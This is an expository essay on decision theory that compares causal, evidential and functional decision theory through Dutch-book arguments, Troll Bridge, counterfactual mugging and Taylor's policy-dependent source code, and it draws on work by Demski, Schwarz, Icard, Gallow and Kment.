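One critic imagined an agent that takes one box only when random exploration forces it to. This agent plans to take both boxes and sell the bet, but if exploration overrides the plan, it may still hold the bet when it finds the $10, so it is not certain to lose money. Demski replied that CDT still recommends the losing trades, even if the agent's program sometimes fails to carry them out.

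Another objection is that, between the two offers, the agent learns which action it is taking. Demski answers that an agent considering an action does not yet know whether it will take that action. He adds that if the agent was going to sell the bet back no matter what it learned, it should not have bought the bet.

But the bookie's plan works only if the agent doesn't look ahead. An agent that knows about both offers can work out that it would sell the bet back at a loss, so it can refuse to buy it.

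### A loss that the agent can foresee

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case in which looking ahead does not help. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses an average of 25 cents.

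Under CDT, he should still buy a box. Whatever the seller predicted, at least one box contains money, so his probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1. At least one box must then have a probability of 50% or more, which gives it an expected value of at least $1.50. CDT treats the contents as fixed, so he expects a profit of at least 50 cents from buying that box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he treats that purchase as an event to predict, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

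*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains that the usual argument for two-boxing rests on the idea that one shouldn't choose an act one knows to be worse than some identifiable alternative. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this idea for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. The extended principle rules out the buyer's sequence, which is certain to leave him 20 cents worse off than declining twice.

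Followers of CDT might reply that a rational buyer would be unpredictable. If he chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict, he would find the $3 half the time and make a profit on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs to be only slightly better than chance. If she were right 60% of the time, she could put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer's box would be worth 90 cents on average, but a follower of CDT would still value at least one of the boxes at $1.125 or more. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly. If she can see him toss a coin, she can empty both boxes when he does.

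Another reply is that a decision maker's perspective reasonably changes over time. Like the agent about to be copied, a follower of CDT facing Newcomb's problem would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, but only before the prediction, while she can still affect it. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation for Newcomb's problem, but point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer can't influence it on either day.

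Schwarz proves that CDT satisfies one principle of consistency over time: if CDT ranks a plan best for someone who expects to follow it, it will still rank the rest of the plan best for her later. This doesn't help the buyer, because no plan open to him meets the condition. If he expects to decline both offers, he should think the seller probably foresaw this and filled both boxes, so he would rather buy one. If he expects to buy a particular box, he would rather buy the other.

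The buyer could also modify CDT. If he followed on Tuesday whatever plan had looked best on Monday, he would not pay the 20 cents, but he would still lose money on average when there was no Monday offer. A more thorough change would be to plan for the worst of several sets of probabilities, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. Each box is probably empty under one of these sets, so he would buy neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more under every set. This change keeps CDT's best-known recommendation but gives up its rule of maximizing expected value with a single set of probabilities.

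*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) shows that EDT can be exploited too, so the buyer's mistake isn't a reason to trust EDT in every case. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a coin toss determines how often someone wakes up, and she can't remember her earlier awakenings. If she follows EDT, she treats accepting a bet as evidence that she accepts it every time she wakes, so she counts its payoff once for each awakening. In some versions of the problem, a bookie can use this to guarantee that she loses money.

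Even if the two expectations must agree, it remains open which should change. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, mentions a view on which people deliberating should regard their actions as evidentially independent of the past. On this view, taking only the opaque box is no evidence that the predictor filled it. The conditional expectations then match CDT's, so a follower of EDT also takes both boxes.

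### Learning counterfactuals from experience

If an agent's counterfactual estimates are wrong, experience might correct them. Demski considers this possibility in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, under what he calls the subjective theory of counterfactuals. The theory only gives rules for making an agent's counterfactual beliefs coherent, and doesn't identify the correct counterfactuals. Similarly, the rules of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but don't determine how likely rain is.

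One permissive form of CDT allows almost any counterfactual beliefs. Its main rule is that if an agent takes an action, the true counterfactual about that action must match what happens. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual by taking the action.

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the small Newcomb game with $1 and $10, and let p be its current probability of taking one box. It considers two hypotheses about what each choice would pay:

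| | Causal hypothesis | Logical hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | $10 × p | $10 |
| Taking both boxes | $1 + $10 × p | $1 |

If the agent is almost certain to take both boxes, p is close to zero, and both hypotheses predict that it will get about $1. They differ only in what they predict for one-boxing, which the agent doesn't try.

Even a round in which p is 1/2 need not refute the causal hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, taking one box is worth $5 in expectation and taking both is worth $6, while under the logical hypothesis they are worth $10 and $1. The agent takes one box and gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicts. But a believer in the causal hypothesis can say that the opaque box was full and that taking both boxes would have paid $11. Nobody ever sees what the other choice would have paid, so this belief can last forever.

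Demski imagines the hypotheses as traders in a market like the one in logical induction. Suppose most of the money backs the causal hypothesis, so a claim to the payoff of one-boxing costs $5 and a claim to the payoff of two-boxing costs $6. A trader who believes the logical hypothesis buys a one-boxing claim and sells a two-boxing claim.

If the agent takes one box, the one-boxing claim rises to $10, so the trader gains $5 on it. But the market's estimate of what two-boxing would have paid is now $11, so she loses $5 on the claim she sold for $6. If the agent takes both boxes and gets $1, she gains $5 on the two-boxing claim. But the one-boxing claim falls to zero, because the market price now reflects an empty opaque box, and she loses $5 on it. She breaks even either way, although she was right about the payoff of the action the agent took.

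If the bets were conditional instead, the market would refund any bet about the action the agent didn't take, so the trader would gain $5 in either case. People who backed the causal hypothesis would lose money, and the market would learn the logical hypothesis. Demski preferred this outcome. He thought no trader could profit from the logical hypothesis under permissive CDT, but he left this as a question to check.

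The researcher Sam Eisenstat defended the agent that keeps believing the causal hypothesis. The agent might think that the predictor puts $10 in the opaque box only when the agent takes one box as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money, a belief that no experiment could refute. Demski replied that such a predictor is possible, but that this doesn't justify a learning method that favours the causal hypothesis forever in the ordinary game.

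### Troll Bridge

An agent can avoid these difficulties by using its conditional estimates as its counterfactual ones. Demski calls this the inferential theory of counterfactuals. To evaluate an action, the agent adds it to what it knows, as if it were a piece of news, and works out what follows. EDT does this with probabilities, and the proof-based agents described earlier do it with axioms. The two estimates can't differ, so nobody can profit from a difference between them. (Demski thinks that Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism combines the inferential theory with the subjective one, although the two start from very different ideas.)

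Demski rejects the inferential theory because of a problem that *Troll Bridge* explains using Eisenstat's results. In this problem, an agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will destroy the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, not crossing is worth 0, and having the bridge destroyed is worth −10.

In the simplest version, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's formal system, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the bridge is safe. The agent takes the action with the highest value it can prove, using a form of the proof method that avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The argument that it will refuse to cross goes as follows:

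1. Suppose that the system proves P.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its code, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
4. The system has therefore proved two different results of crossing, which together imply that the agent doesn't cross. But the system can also verify from the code that the agent does cross, so it is inconsistent.
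5. Since the system is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if the agent crosses, it gets −10, which is what P states. So if P is provable, P is true.
7. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.
8. The system also proves that staying leads to 0. Unless it is inconsistent, it proves nothing better about crossing, so the agent stays.

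The refusal to cross is understandable, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its proof system is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But that should leave it unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, this agent is certain that the bridge would collapse, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because it would need a proof that crossing was safe before crossing, and therefore a proof of its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can provide. The reply was that one shouldn't judge an action by first assuming that only a mad person would take it. A chess player who assumes she would have to be mad to make a certain move will also expect to play the rest of the game badly. She may then reject a good move only because she wasn't going to make it.

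The chess comparison is more persuasive when the agent can weigh risks. In the probabilistic version, the agent gives a probability of zero to anything that it can disprove, and it follows these rules:

- If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses.
- If its probability of staying is zero, it stays.
- Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional value, and it stays if they are equal.

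The rules about zero probabilities are a form of the chicken rule. The troll now destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing. Suppose the agent has a proof of P. The conditional value of crossing is then −10, less than the value of staying, so the agent could cross only because of the rule about zero probabilities, and the troll would destroy the bridge. A proof of P would again make P true, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.

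An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of disaster would ordinarily value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. This agent values crossing at −10, however unlikely it initially thought a disaster was. It would refuse to cross even if the penalty for losing the bridge were only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would bring that penalty and not the gain of 10.

According to *Troll Bridge*, experience doesn't help either. An agent that uses logical induction and sometimes explores may cross many times, getting 10 each time, and then stop crossing once it finds the proof. In this version, the troll also destroys the bridge when the agent crosses only to explore.

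Changing the details of the agent's code does not necessarily avoid the problem. A reader pointed out that the proof fails if the agent has a different default action, such as crossing when the two values are equal. But the proof works again if the troll treats crossing by default as another bad reason.

The original version of Eisenstat's problem had no troll. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, one action pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, and any other action pays 5. The paper argues against Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths could separate the real consequences of an action from the spurious ones. In this problem, there is a proof that the better action pays 0, and no proof of comparable length that it pays its true value of 10.

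A general ban on arguments that use Löb's theorem would prevent some good decisions. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length and applies it to a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough. Because the theorem has a version for proofs of limited length, limiting how long the agent can search for such arguments would not necessarily prevent the bad decisions they can lead to.

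### Agreement in fact but not in a hypothetical

An agent that follows permissive CDT can cross the bridge, because it can expect a good result from crossing even if it has a proof that crossing leads to −10. But a bookie can exploit the agent if its counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. As a compromise, Demski proposes that the two expectations should agree in the agent's actual situation but may differ in a situation the agent only considers.

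He gives an example of an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. They are equal, so the bookie has nothing to exploit. To see whether the Troll Bridge argument still works, suppose that the agent's system proved P:

1. The conditional value of crossing would fall to −10, because the agent would be certain of P.
2. The counterfactual value could remain 10, because nothing requires it to follow the proof.
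3. The agent chooses by its counterfactual values, so it would cross because crossing looked best.
4. This isn't a bad reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and the agent would get 10.
5. A proof of P would therefore not make P true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the argument gives the agent no proof of P.

Since the agent doesn't find a proof of P, its conditional value for crossing stays at 10. The counterfactual and conditional expectations would have differed only if the agent had found one.

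Lewis's result does not rule out this proposal. His proof requires the equality to hold whatever a person might learn, including whether B is true, while Demski requires it only for the beliefs the agent has when it chooses.

The troll could respond by destroying the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski answers that such a troll punishes every agent that doesn't reason as EDT does, and an agent that follows EDT doesn't cross. No agent could then cross safely, so refusing to cross would no longer be a mistake.

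A reader doubted that the compromise escapes the argument. On Demski's view, a counterfactual about the action the agent takes has to match what happens. If the agent had a proof that crossing leads to −10 but crossed because it expected 10, it could see that its expectation contradicted the proof, which makes the expectation look like a bad reason to cross. Demski replied that the kind of agent he describes would never find such a proof. The reply is consistent, but it assumes that someone can build such an agent, and Demski had not shown how.

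In his example, he chose the values so that they matched. A learning agent would need rules that make them match, and he calls the theory that would supply them restrictive counterfactual decision theory. The rules must make the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as it gains experience, at least when it gets good feedback. But they must not force the two to be equal at all times, because a proof of P would then lower both and the agent would refuse to cross.

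Demski suggested two ways to find such rules. One is to add axioms to permissive CDT until the agent learns the logical hypothesis in the repeated Newcomb game without failing at Troll Bridge. The other is to use the new kind of conditional bet described earlier, whose price would not have to follow proofs. An agent using these bets would probably still need the chicken rule, but it could also cross because the bets made crossing look good, and that might be enough to block the argument. As of 2021, Demski had not constructed either kind of agent or proved what it would learn, though he thought these approaches had a high chance of essentially solving the problem of counterfactuals.

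Even a complete theory of this kind would not settle every problem that involves a predictor. It would not be updateless, so it would not cover cases like the one with two transparent boxes. It also would not always recommend one-boxing in the original problem. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does about what the agent will choose, the agent learns nothing new about the prediction from its choice. Conditioning then recommends taking both boxes, and a counterfactual that agrees with it does too.

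## Supposing that the program had been a different one

Conditioning on an action works only while the reasoner hasn't ruled that action out. Once Taylor's robot had run A and learned that it returns X, it could not use conditioning or material conditionals to work out what would have happened if it had taken Y. Yet people often want to evaluate an alternative after they know what a program did. For example, an engineer investigating a crash knows which command the control program gave and wants to find out whether another command would have prevented the crash.

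### When reviewers know different amounts

Suppose the robot must choose between X, which pays $5, and Y, which pays $10, and two engineers review its program, A. One of them hasn't worked out what A returns. She gives Y a 30% chance and expects $10 given Y and $5 given X, so she says the robot should take Y. Her colleague has run A and knows that it returns X. Although he knows more than she does, he has no conditional estimate for Y, so he can't criticize the choice by saying that the robot would have done better with Y.

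Taylor considered this the main problem with counterfactual nonrealism. If the verdict on an action depends on what each judge has worked out, it is hard for one agent to assess whether another acted well. A reader replied that the judge who knows more is more right. That is true about what A returns, but it doesn't settle whether X was a mistake, because the engineer who knows more has no opinion about Y for the other to defer to.

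### Counterfactual mugging

An agent can also learn too much before acting. Demski's story about a predictor and a coin is a version of the problem in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. In Nesov's version, a perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 on tails. On heads, Omega pays her $10,000 if she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money. Paying now will only lose her $100.

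If the agent conditions on what she has seen, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth nothing, so she refuses. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. As *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* explains, the halves in this sum are the probabilities before Omega announces the result. Afterwards heads has a probability of zero and the $10,000 drops out. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, while updateless decision theory recommends paying.

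Some people object that the $4,950 average doesn't show that the agent should pay, because it includes a world where the coin landed heads, and she knows she is not in that world. Defenders of paying answer that decision theory is for working out in advance how to act, when both results are still possible. Neither side will persuade the other, because they disagree about whether to evaluate the choice from before the toss or after it.

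A symmetrical version of the problem makes refusing harder to defend. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 in the actual world whether the coin lands heads or tails, while an agent who always refuses gets nothing.

One critic noticed that ordinary conditioning may already recommend paying in this version. If the agent knows that she will treat heads and tails alike, paying on heads is evidence that she would have paid on tails. The critic suggested asking for $200 on tails, so that she can't simply assume she would decide both cases the same way. An agent who always pays would still gain $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails.

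Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT with a more realistic case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't force her to pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. She values her survival at $1,000,000. Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep her money once she is safely in the city. If she is the kind of person who would keep it, her expected loss is 99% of $1,000,000, or $990,000, because the driver will probably leave her behind, compared with $10,990 if she is the kind who would pay.

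Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an action beforehand, it is also rational to act as if one had committed to it. Schwarz rejects this in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer would probably not have threatened a person known to refuse, but since this person has been threatened, Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

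Even someone who agrees with Schwarz may want to know what the other policy would have earned. A program has only one policy, so it either pays Omega on tails or doesn't. Evaluating the other policy therefore means supposing that the program had been a different one.

### Editing the program in one place

One reader of Taylor's essay thought the solution was simple. In the world where the robot takes Y, its code is not A but A′, which is exactly like A except in this one situation:

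```
A'(observations):
    if these are the observations the robot had, return Y
    otherwise, return A(observations)
```

This supposition passes the consistency test, because A′ returns Y on those observations. The engineer who has run A can also use the supposition, since he can know what A returns and still work out what would follow if the program were A′.

Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, gives an exact definition of a similar kind of edit, which he calls an intervention. He treats a program as a procedure that changes the values of variables until it stops. An intervention turns it into a new program in which certain variables keep chosen values throughout the run:

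1. Add instructions at the start that set those variables to the chosen values.
2. Before each original instruction, add a check. If the instruction would change one of those variables, carry it out in every other respect but leave the variable as it is.

It matters that the values stay fixed for the whole run. In one of Icard's examples, Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help him if he were in trouble, but not if the other was already helping. The program has four steps:

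1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't helping, Bea decides to help.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't helping, Cam decides to help.
3. Bea helps if she has decided to.
4. Cam helps if he has decided to.

If we set only "Alf is in trouble", both neighbours decide to help and both go. If we also hold "Bea is helping" fixed from the start, Cam sees her at step 2 and stays at home. So both neighbours would help if Alf were in trouble, but Cam would not help if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping. The usual theories of counterfactuals don't allow both claims to be true. They imply that if both neighbours would help, Cam would still help when we add Bea's help to the supposition.

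The same issue arises for the robot. Changing only the last instruction of A leaves the robot's earlier calculations unchanged, but fixing its choice at Y from the start may also alter any of those calculations that use the choice. Anyone who asks what would have followed from Y therefore has to specify where in the program the change is made.

Icard's method also covers programs that use random numbers. In a race, a tortoise starts at position 1 and moves forward one place per step. A hare starts at 0, and at each step has a 1/4 chance of jumping forward between one and seven places. In the actual race, the hare jumped one place at the first step, rested at the second and jumped three places at the third, which took it to 4, level with the tortoise. Would it still have caught up if it hadn't jumped at the first step? Icard answers with three steps that he takes from Pearl:

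1. Use the actual race to work out the random draws.
2. Edit the program so that the hare stays at 0 at the first step.
3. Run the edited program with the same draws.

The hare now reaches only 3 at the third step, so it has not caught up. The actual race ended at that step, so we have no fourth draw to reuse. To catch up at the next step, the hare would have to jump at least two places, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7, or 3/14.

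When we imagine an edit, we also have to separate what a mechanism guarantees from what happened by luck. Icard imagines an exam at which every student has a pencil or can borrow one. If five more students had come, would they also have had pencils? They would if someone makes sure that there are as many pencils as students. If there just happened to be enough, they probably wouldn't. Similarly, if two programs agree because they share a file, editing the file changes both, but if they agree by coincidence, editing one doesn't change the other.

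Even the full code may not reveal everything that an edit would affect. Icard proves that no general method can decide whether one variable in a program directly influences another. A search will eventually find such an influence if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't.

### Letting the code depend on the policy

Taylor's own proposal, policy-dependent source code, is broader. An agent that supposes it had a different policy should also suppose that it had different source code. She regarded A′ as a special case that changes the code as little as possible. Applied to the robot, her argument goes as follows:

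1. The robot saw that its code was A, and it took X.
2. If it had taken Y instead, it would have had a different policy.
3. A implements only the policy that the robot actually has, so the robot's code would have been some other program, such as B.
4. The robot would therefore have seen that its code was B.

On this view, the robot's original question contained a mistake. The robot changed its action but kept its memory of reading "A", although a robot with a different policy would have read something else. What it would have done then depends on how its new policy responds to reading "B". (One reader pointed out an exception. If someone deceives a robot whose code is B by showing it the code of A, it can read "A" and take Y without any contradiction.)

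Normally, what an agent observes by noon depends only on what it did before noon. Under Taylor's proposal, what the robot reads about its code also depends on what it would do afterwards. The programmers write the code before the robot reads it, and the same code later determines the robot's action, so no signal travels back in time. Taylor accepted that giving up the normal assumption makes problems harder to analyse.

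Vanessa Kosoy compared the robot's source code to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Taylor agreed that they are similar. When the robot learns "my code is A", this is much like learning that a perfect predictor expects it to do whatever A returns. An agent that compares policies has to imagine reading different code for each policy, just as it has to imagine a different prediction for each.

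The proposal removes the disagreement between the two engineers, provided they consider the same alternative program. Both can work out that a robot with program B would have taken Y and received $10. The proposal also avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. An agent that proves its code returns "take the $5" can still ask what an agent with different code would get by taking the $10. The answer is $10, so Taylor thought an agent that reasons this way wouldn't need the chicken rule.

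In counterfactual mugging, an agent using Taylor's method compares a program that pays on tails with one that refuses. It evaluates both as if the coin had not yet been tossed, and prefers the one that pays because it is worth $4,950. But Taylor intended the agent to ignore only its observations in this way, and to keep whatever it has worked out by reasoning.

This makes a difference if Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is odd, and pays $10,000 if it is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd. The agent would favour paying before calculating the digit, but would refuse after working out that it is odd. Demski had mixed feelings about this separation. It felt wrong to him to treat the two kinds of uncertainty so differently, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to treat them alike, except by taking everything one learns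 into account.

### Supposing a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent's supposition as a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses Y in this situation." This is an ordinary possibility, because there could be agents who choose Y. They might not follow FDT, but he doesn't see why that would matter.

One of his reasons for avoiding impossible suppositions is that they lead to beliefs that break the same rule of standard probability theory that logical uncertainty breaks. An agent who supposes that a function returns something it doesn't will presumably still be certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the function returns something else.

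Schwarz also thinks that the supposition in FDT is too broad, because an agent who supposes that FDT recommends a different action must also suppose that everyone who has ever followed FDT in the same situation chose differently. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, and who thinks that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children, even though he is already alive.

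If the man instead supposes that he himself is the kind of person who chooses not to have children, he has no reason to suppose that his father chose differently, unless he thinks they share the trait. If he doesn't think so, he can conclude that he would still exist and would be happier.

But a consistent supposition doesn't determine which observations to keep. Suppose the agent facing Omega imagines being the kind of agent who pays. If she keeps her knowledge that the coin landed tails, this costs her $100. She calculates an expected gain of $4,950 only if she also sets aside the result of the toss. Schwarz thinks that the events leading up to a choice are generally irrelevant to it, so he has no reason to set the result aside.

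### Choosing among the possible programs

Many programs and many kinds of agent return Y. A critic of Taylor's essay objected that this leaves the robot without a definite answer about what would have happened. Taylor agreed that her proposal doesn't single out one program. She said that the choice makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in others we can assume a family of programs. But she accepted that a theoretical problem remains.

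The delivery cart shows when the choice matters. Its program A returned "right" at junction 3. Suppose that whichever way the cart turned, it would next have come to junctions 5 and 4. Here are three programs that turn left at junction 3:

| Program | Junction 3 | Junction 5 | Junction 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with an exception for 3 | Left | Right | Left |
| A with the directions swapped | Left | Left | Right |
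| A program that always turns left | Left | Left | Left |

The answer is the same for all three programs if the owner only wants to know how many minutes a left turn at junction 3 would have saved. But it may differ between them if she wants to know when the cart would have finished its deliveries, so she then has to say more about the program she has in mind.

Another participant in the discussion was not troubled by this. To reason about what would have happened if a broken vase had stayed whole, we first have to delete the fact that it broke and anything that implies it. There are often several ways to do this, and he considered the choice among them a matter of design. That is reasonable for an engineer building a machine, who can decide which edits it should consider. It is less helpful for judging whether a particular answer is correct, because two people can choose different edits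 and both reason correctly.

The smallest edit to the program is not always the best one to imagine. In Troll Bridge, an agent might consider crossing by imagining a special exception in its code, "in this situation, cross". That exception may be the kind of bad reason that the troll punishes. Taylor accepted that many ways of changing the code would be "stupid" in this sense.

### A predictor who has read the old code

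Yudkowsky and Soares considered changing the program and concluded that it doesn't help. They describe a variant of FDT in which the agent asks, "What if I made my decisions using a different decision function?" She goes through a list of functions, works out how much she would gain from using each, and acts as the best one would.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the output of the agent's actual function. If the agent imagines using another function while the predictor still forecasts the actual one, the forecast is unrelated to her choice. To restore the connection, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts it as if it behaved like the other one. She is then back to asking what would happen if a function returned an output it doesn't.

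This objection assumes that the predictor still has the old code. If the programmers had written different code from the start, the predictor would have read that code instead. Suppose she runs whatever code she reads, and that A returns "two boxes" while A′ returns "one box". The value of having A′ depends on when the change happens:

| When A′ replaces A | What the predictor runs | What the agent gets |
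|---|---|---|
| After the predictor reads the code | A | Nothing |
| Before the predictor reads the code | A′ | $1,000,000 |

With A, the agent gets $1,000. A late change therefore makes A′ look worse than A, as CDT implies, and an early change makes it look better, as FDT implies. Neither change requires supposing anything impossible, because A′ does return "one box". So Yudkowsky and Soares are right about a change that affects only the agent, but not about an early one.

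An early change alters both programs only if they have a common origin. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Changing the human calculator's history would not change the alien one. The same is true of the dividing program and the last-digit program if different people wrote them independently. If the owner supposes that, in place of the dividing program, someone had written one that defects, the last-digit program still cooperates and her program wins $3. A follower of FDT who thinks both programs must change together needs a different supposition.

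### Programs that would exist only in a different world

An early change also has a drawback. Demski pointed out that if the robot's code had been B, something must have led its programmers to write B, and Taylor accepted this. The differences would extend back to something like a different random event, different initial conditions or different laws of physics. None of these is contradictory, but the accumulated differences could make the imagined world a poor guide to the actual one.

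Suppose an agent has chosen between left and right many times and has learned to go left, because left has always yielded 10 while right yields 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite all this experience. Demski suggested that such a program might be most likely to exist in a world where this situation almost never comes up, and where going right would probably yield 100. If the agent relied on that estimate, it would go right and get 5.

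He developed the objection with a series of "exception" agents, each with a special rule in its code. Exception agent N goes right if it has made at least N choices and has gone right in at most 1/N of them. Suppose the worlds that produce such agents vary widely, and one in ten has far higher payoffs than are possible in the actual world. We would expect about one of the first ten exception agents to live in one of these high-payoff worlds. Suppose it is agent 10.

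When the real agent has gone right in no more than 10% of its choices, exception agent 10 would go right. Exception agent 10 is rich, so going right looks excellent to the real agent. It goes right until it has done so in more than 10% of its choices, then goes left until the proportion falls, and repeats the cycle. It never learns to go left more than about 90% of the time, so it averages about 9.5 per choice when it could get 10. As in the example of the rich and poor worlds, the agent chooses an action because it is a sign of good fortune. Demski stressed that he was guessing how such an agent would reason and that this result was far from obvious.

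Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals require something even stranger. Suppose the agent is trying to maximize a quantity that rises whenever it goes left. If it goes right on the tenth choice, there are three possible explanations:

- Going right maximizes that quantity after all.
- The agent is really maximizing something else.
- The agent isn't maximizing anything.

A logical counterfactual keeps the agent's code fixed, so it requires the first explanation, which Taylor found the hardest to imagine. She added that an agent with many odd exceptions would have evidence that it came from a process that produces agents with complicated goals. She expected her proposal to have much in common with EDT, since in both the kind of agent one is depends on one's policy.

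Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still thought it would fail in his example. Taylor's reply is a good argument against logical counterfactuals, but it doesn't correct the agent's estimate. The agent can avoid the misleading worlds by keeping the actual history and changing its code only at the last moment, but then a predictor who read the code earlier will have read the old version.

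### Human choices in a deterministic world

Philosophers face a similar choice between a last-minute change and a different past when they discuss people. Suppose the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe determine everything that happens, and you chose tea this morning. If you had chosen coffee, it seems either something would have broken a law of nature or the universe would have started differently. David Lewis accepted a small violation of the laws shortly before the choice, which is like editing a program at the last moment. Cian Dorr keeps the laws and accepts a past that differs all the way back to the beginning, which is closer to Taylor's proposal.

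Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, shows that both answers cause trouble for CDT. He calls a violation of the laws a miracle and offers you two bets:

| | No miracle ever happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

You are certain that miracles never happen, so you should obviously take bet a. But suppose a miracle would have happened if you had chosen differently. If you are going to take bet a, you will get $10, but bet b would have paid $11. If you are going to take bet b, you will get $1, but bet a would have paid nothing. Bet b looks $1 better in either case, so CDT recommends it. Dorr's answer has the same problem with a similar bet on the initial state of the universe.

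Gallow's solution is to hold fixed whatever your choice doesn't causally influence. If you had taken bet b, there would have been no miracle. Also, if you had taken bet b, the universe would have started as it did. But he denies that you can always infer what follows from two such conclusions together. Otherwise, these two would imply that if you had taken bet b, you would still have taken bet a.

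The same restriction would let Taylor's robot say that if it had taken Y, its code would have been A, and that its observations would have been the same, without concluding that it would have taken X. But a rule that holds fixed whatever a choice doesn't causally influence also holds fixed the contents of Newcomb's opaque box, so it gives CDT's answer, not the one FDT was designed to give.

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also holds fixed the facts that a decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws. But he adds that you should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. He applies this to a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. Let P be the claim that the laws and the state of the world yesterday already guarantee that you will not raise your arm:

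| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If you treat P as fixed, raising your arm is $9 better whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends raising it. But if you are certain that the world is deterministic, you know that P is false if you raise your arm and true if you don't. You will therefore lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you keep it down. Kment concludes that you should keep it down.

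In his theory, you should follow EDT if you are certain that facts beyond your influence determine your action, and CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, you should average the two theories' assessments, weighted by your beliefs. A deterministic program that knows its code and observations determine its choice should therefore follow EDT and take one box in Newcomb's problem.

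This works only until the robot works out that A returns X on its observations. It then knows that Y is incompatible with facts it can't influence, so it can't consistently make the assumption that Kment requires. The robot can avoid this problem by supposing that its code was different, but then it has to give up one of the facts that Kment holds fixed.

### Taylor's later doubts

Taylor never presented policy-dependent source code as a finished theory. She thought someone was more likely to complete it than a theory of logical counterfactuals, because it doesn't begin with a contradiction. Her later work on linear logic made her less comfortable with it. When a reader then asked which of her writings on decision theory to read, she recommended the essay containing the proposal, but warned that the approach works less well than she had believed when she wrote the essay.
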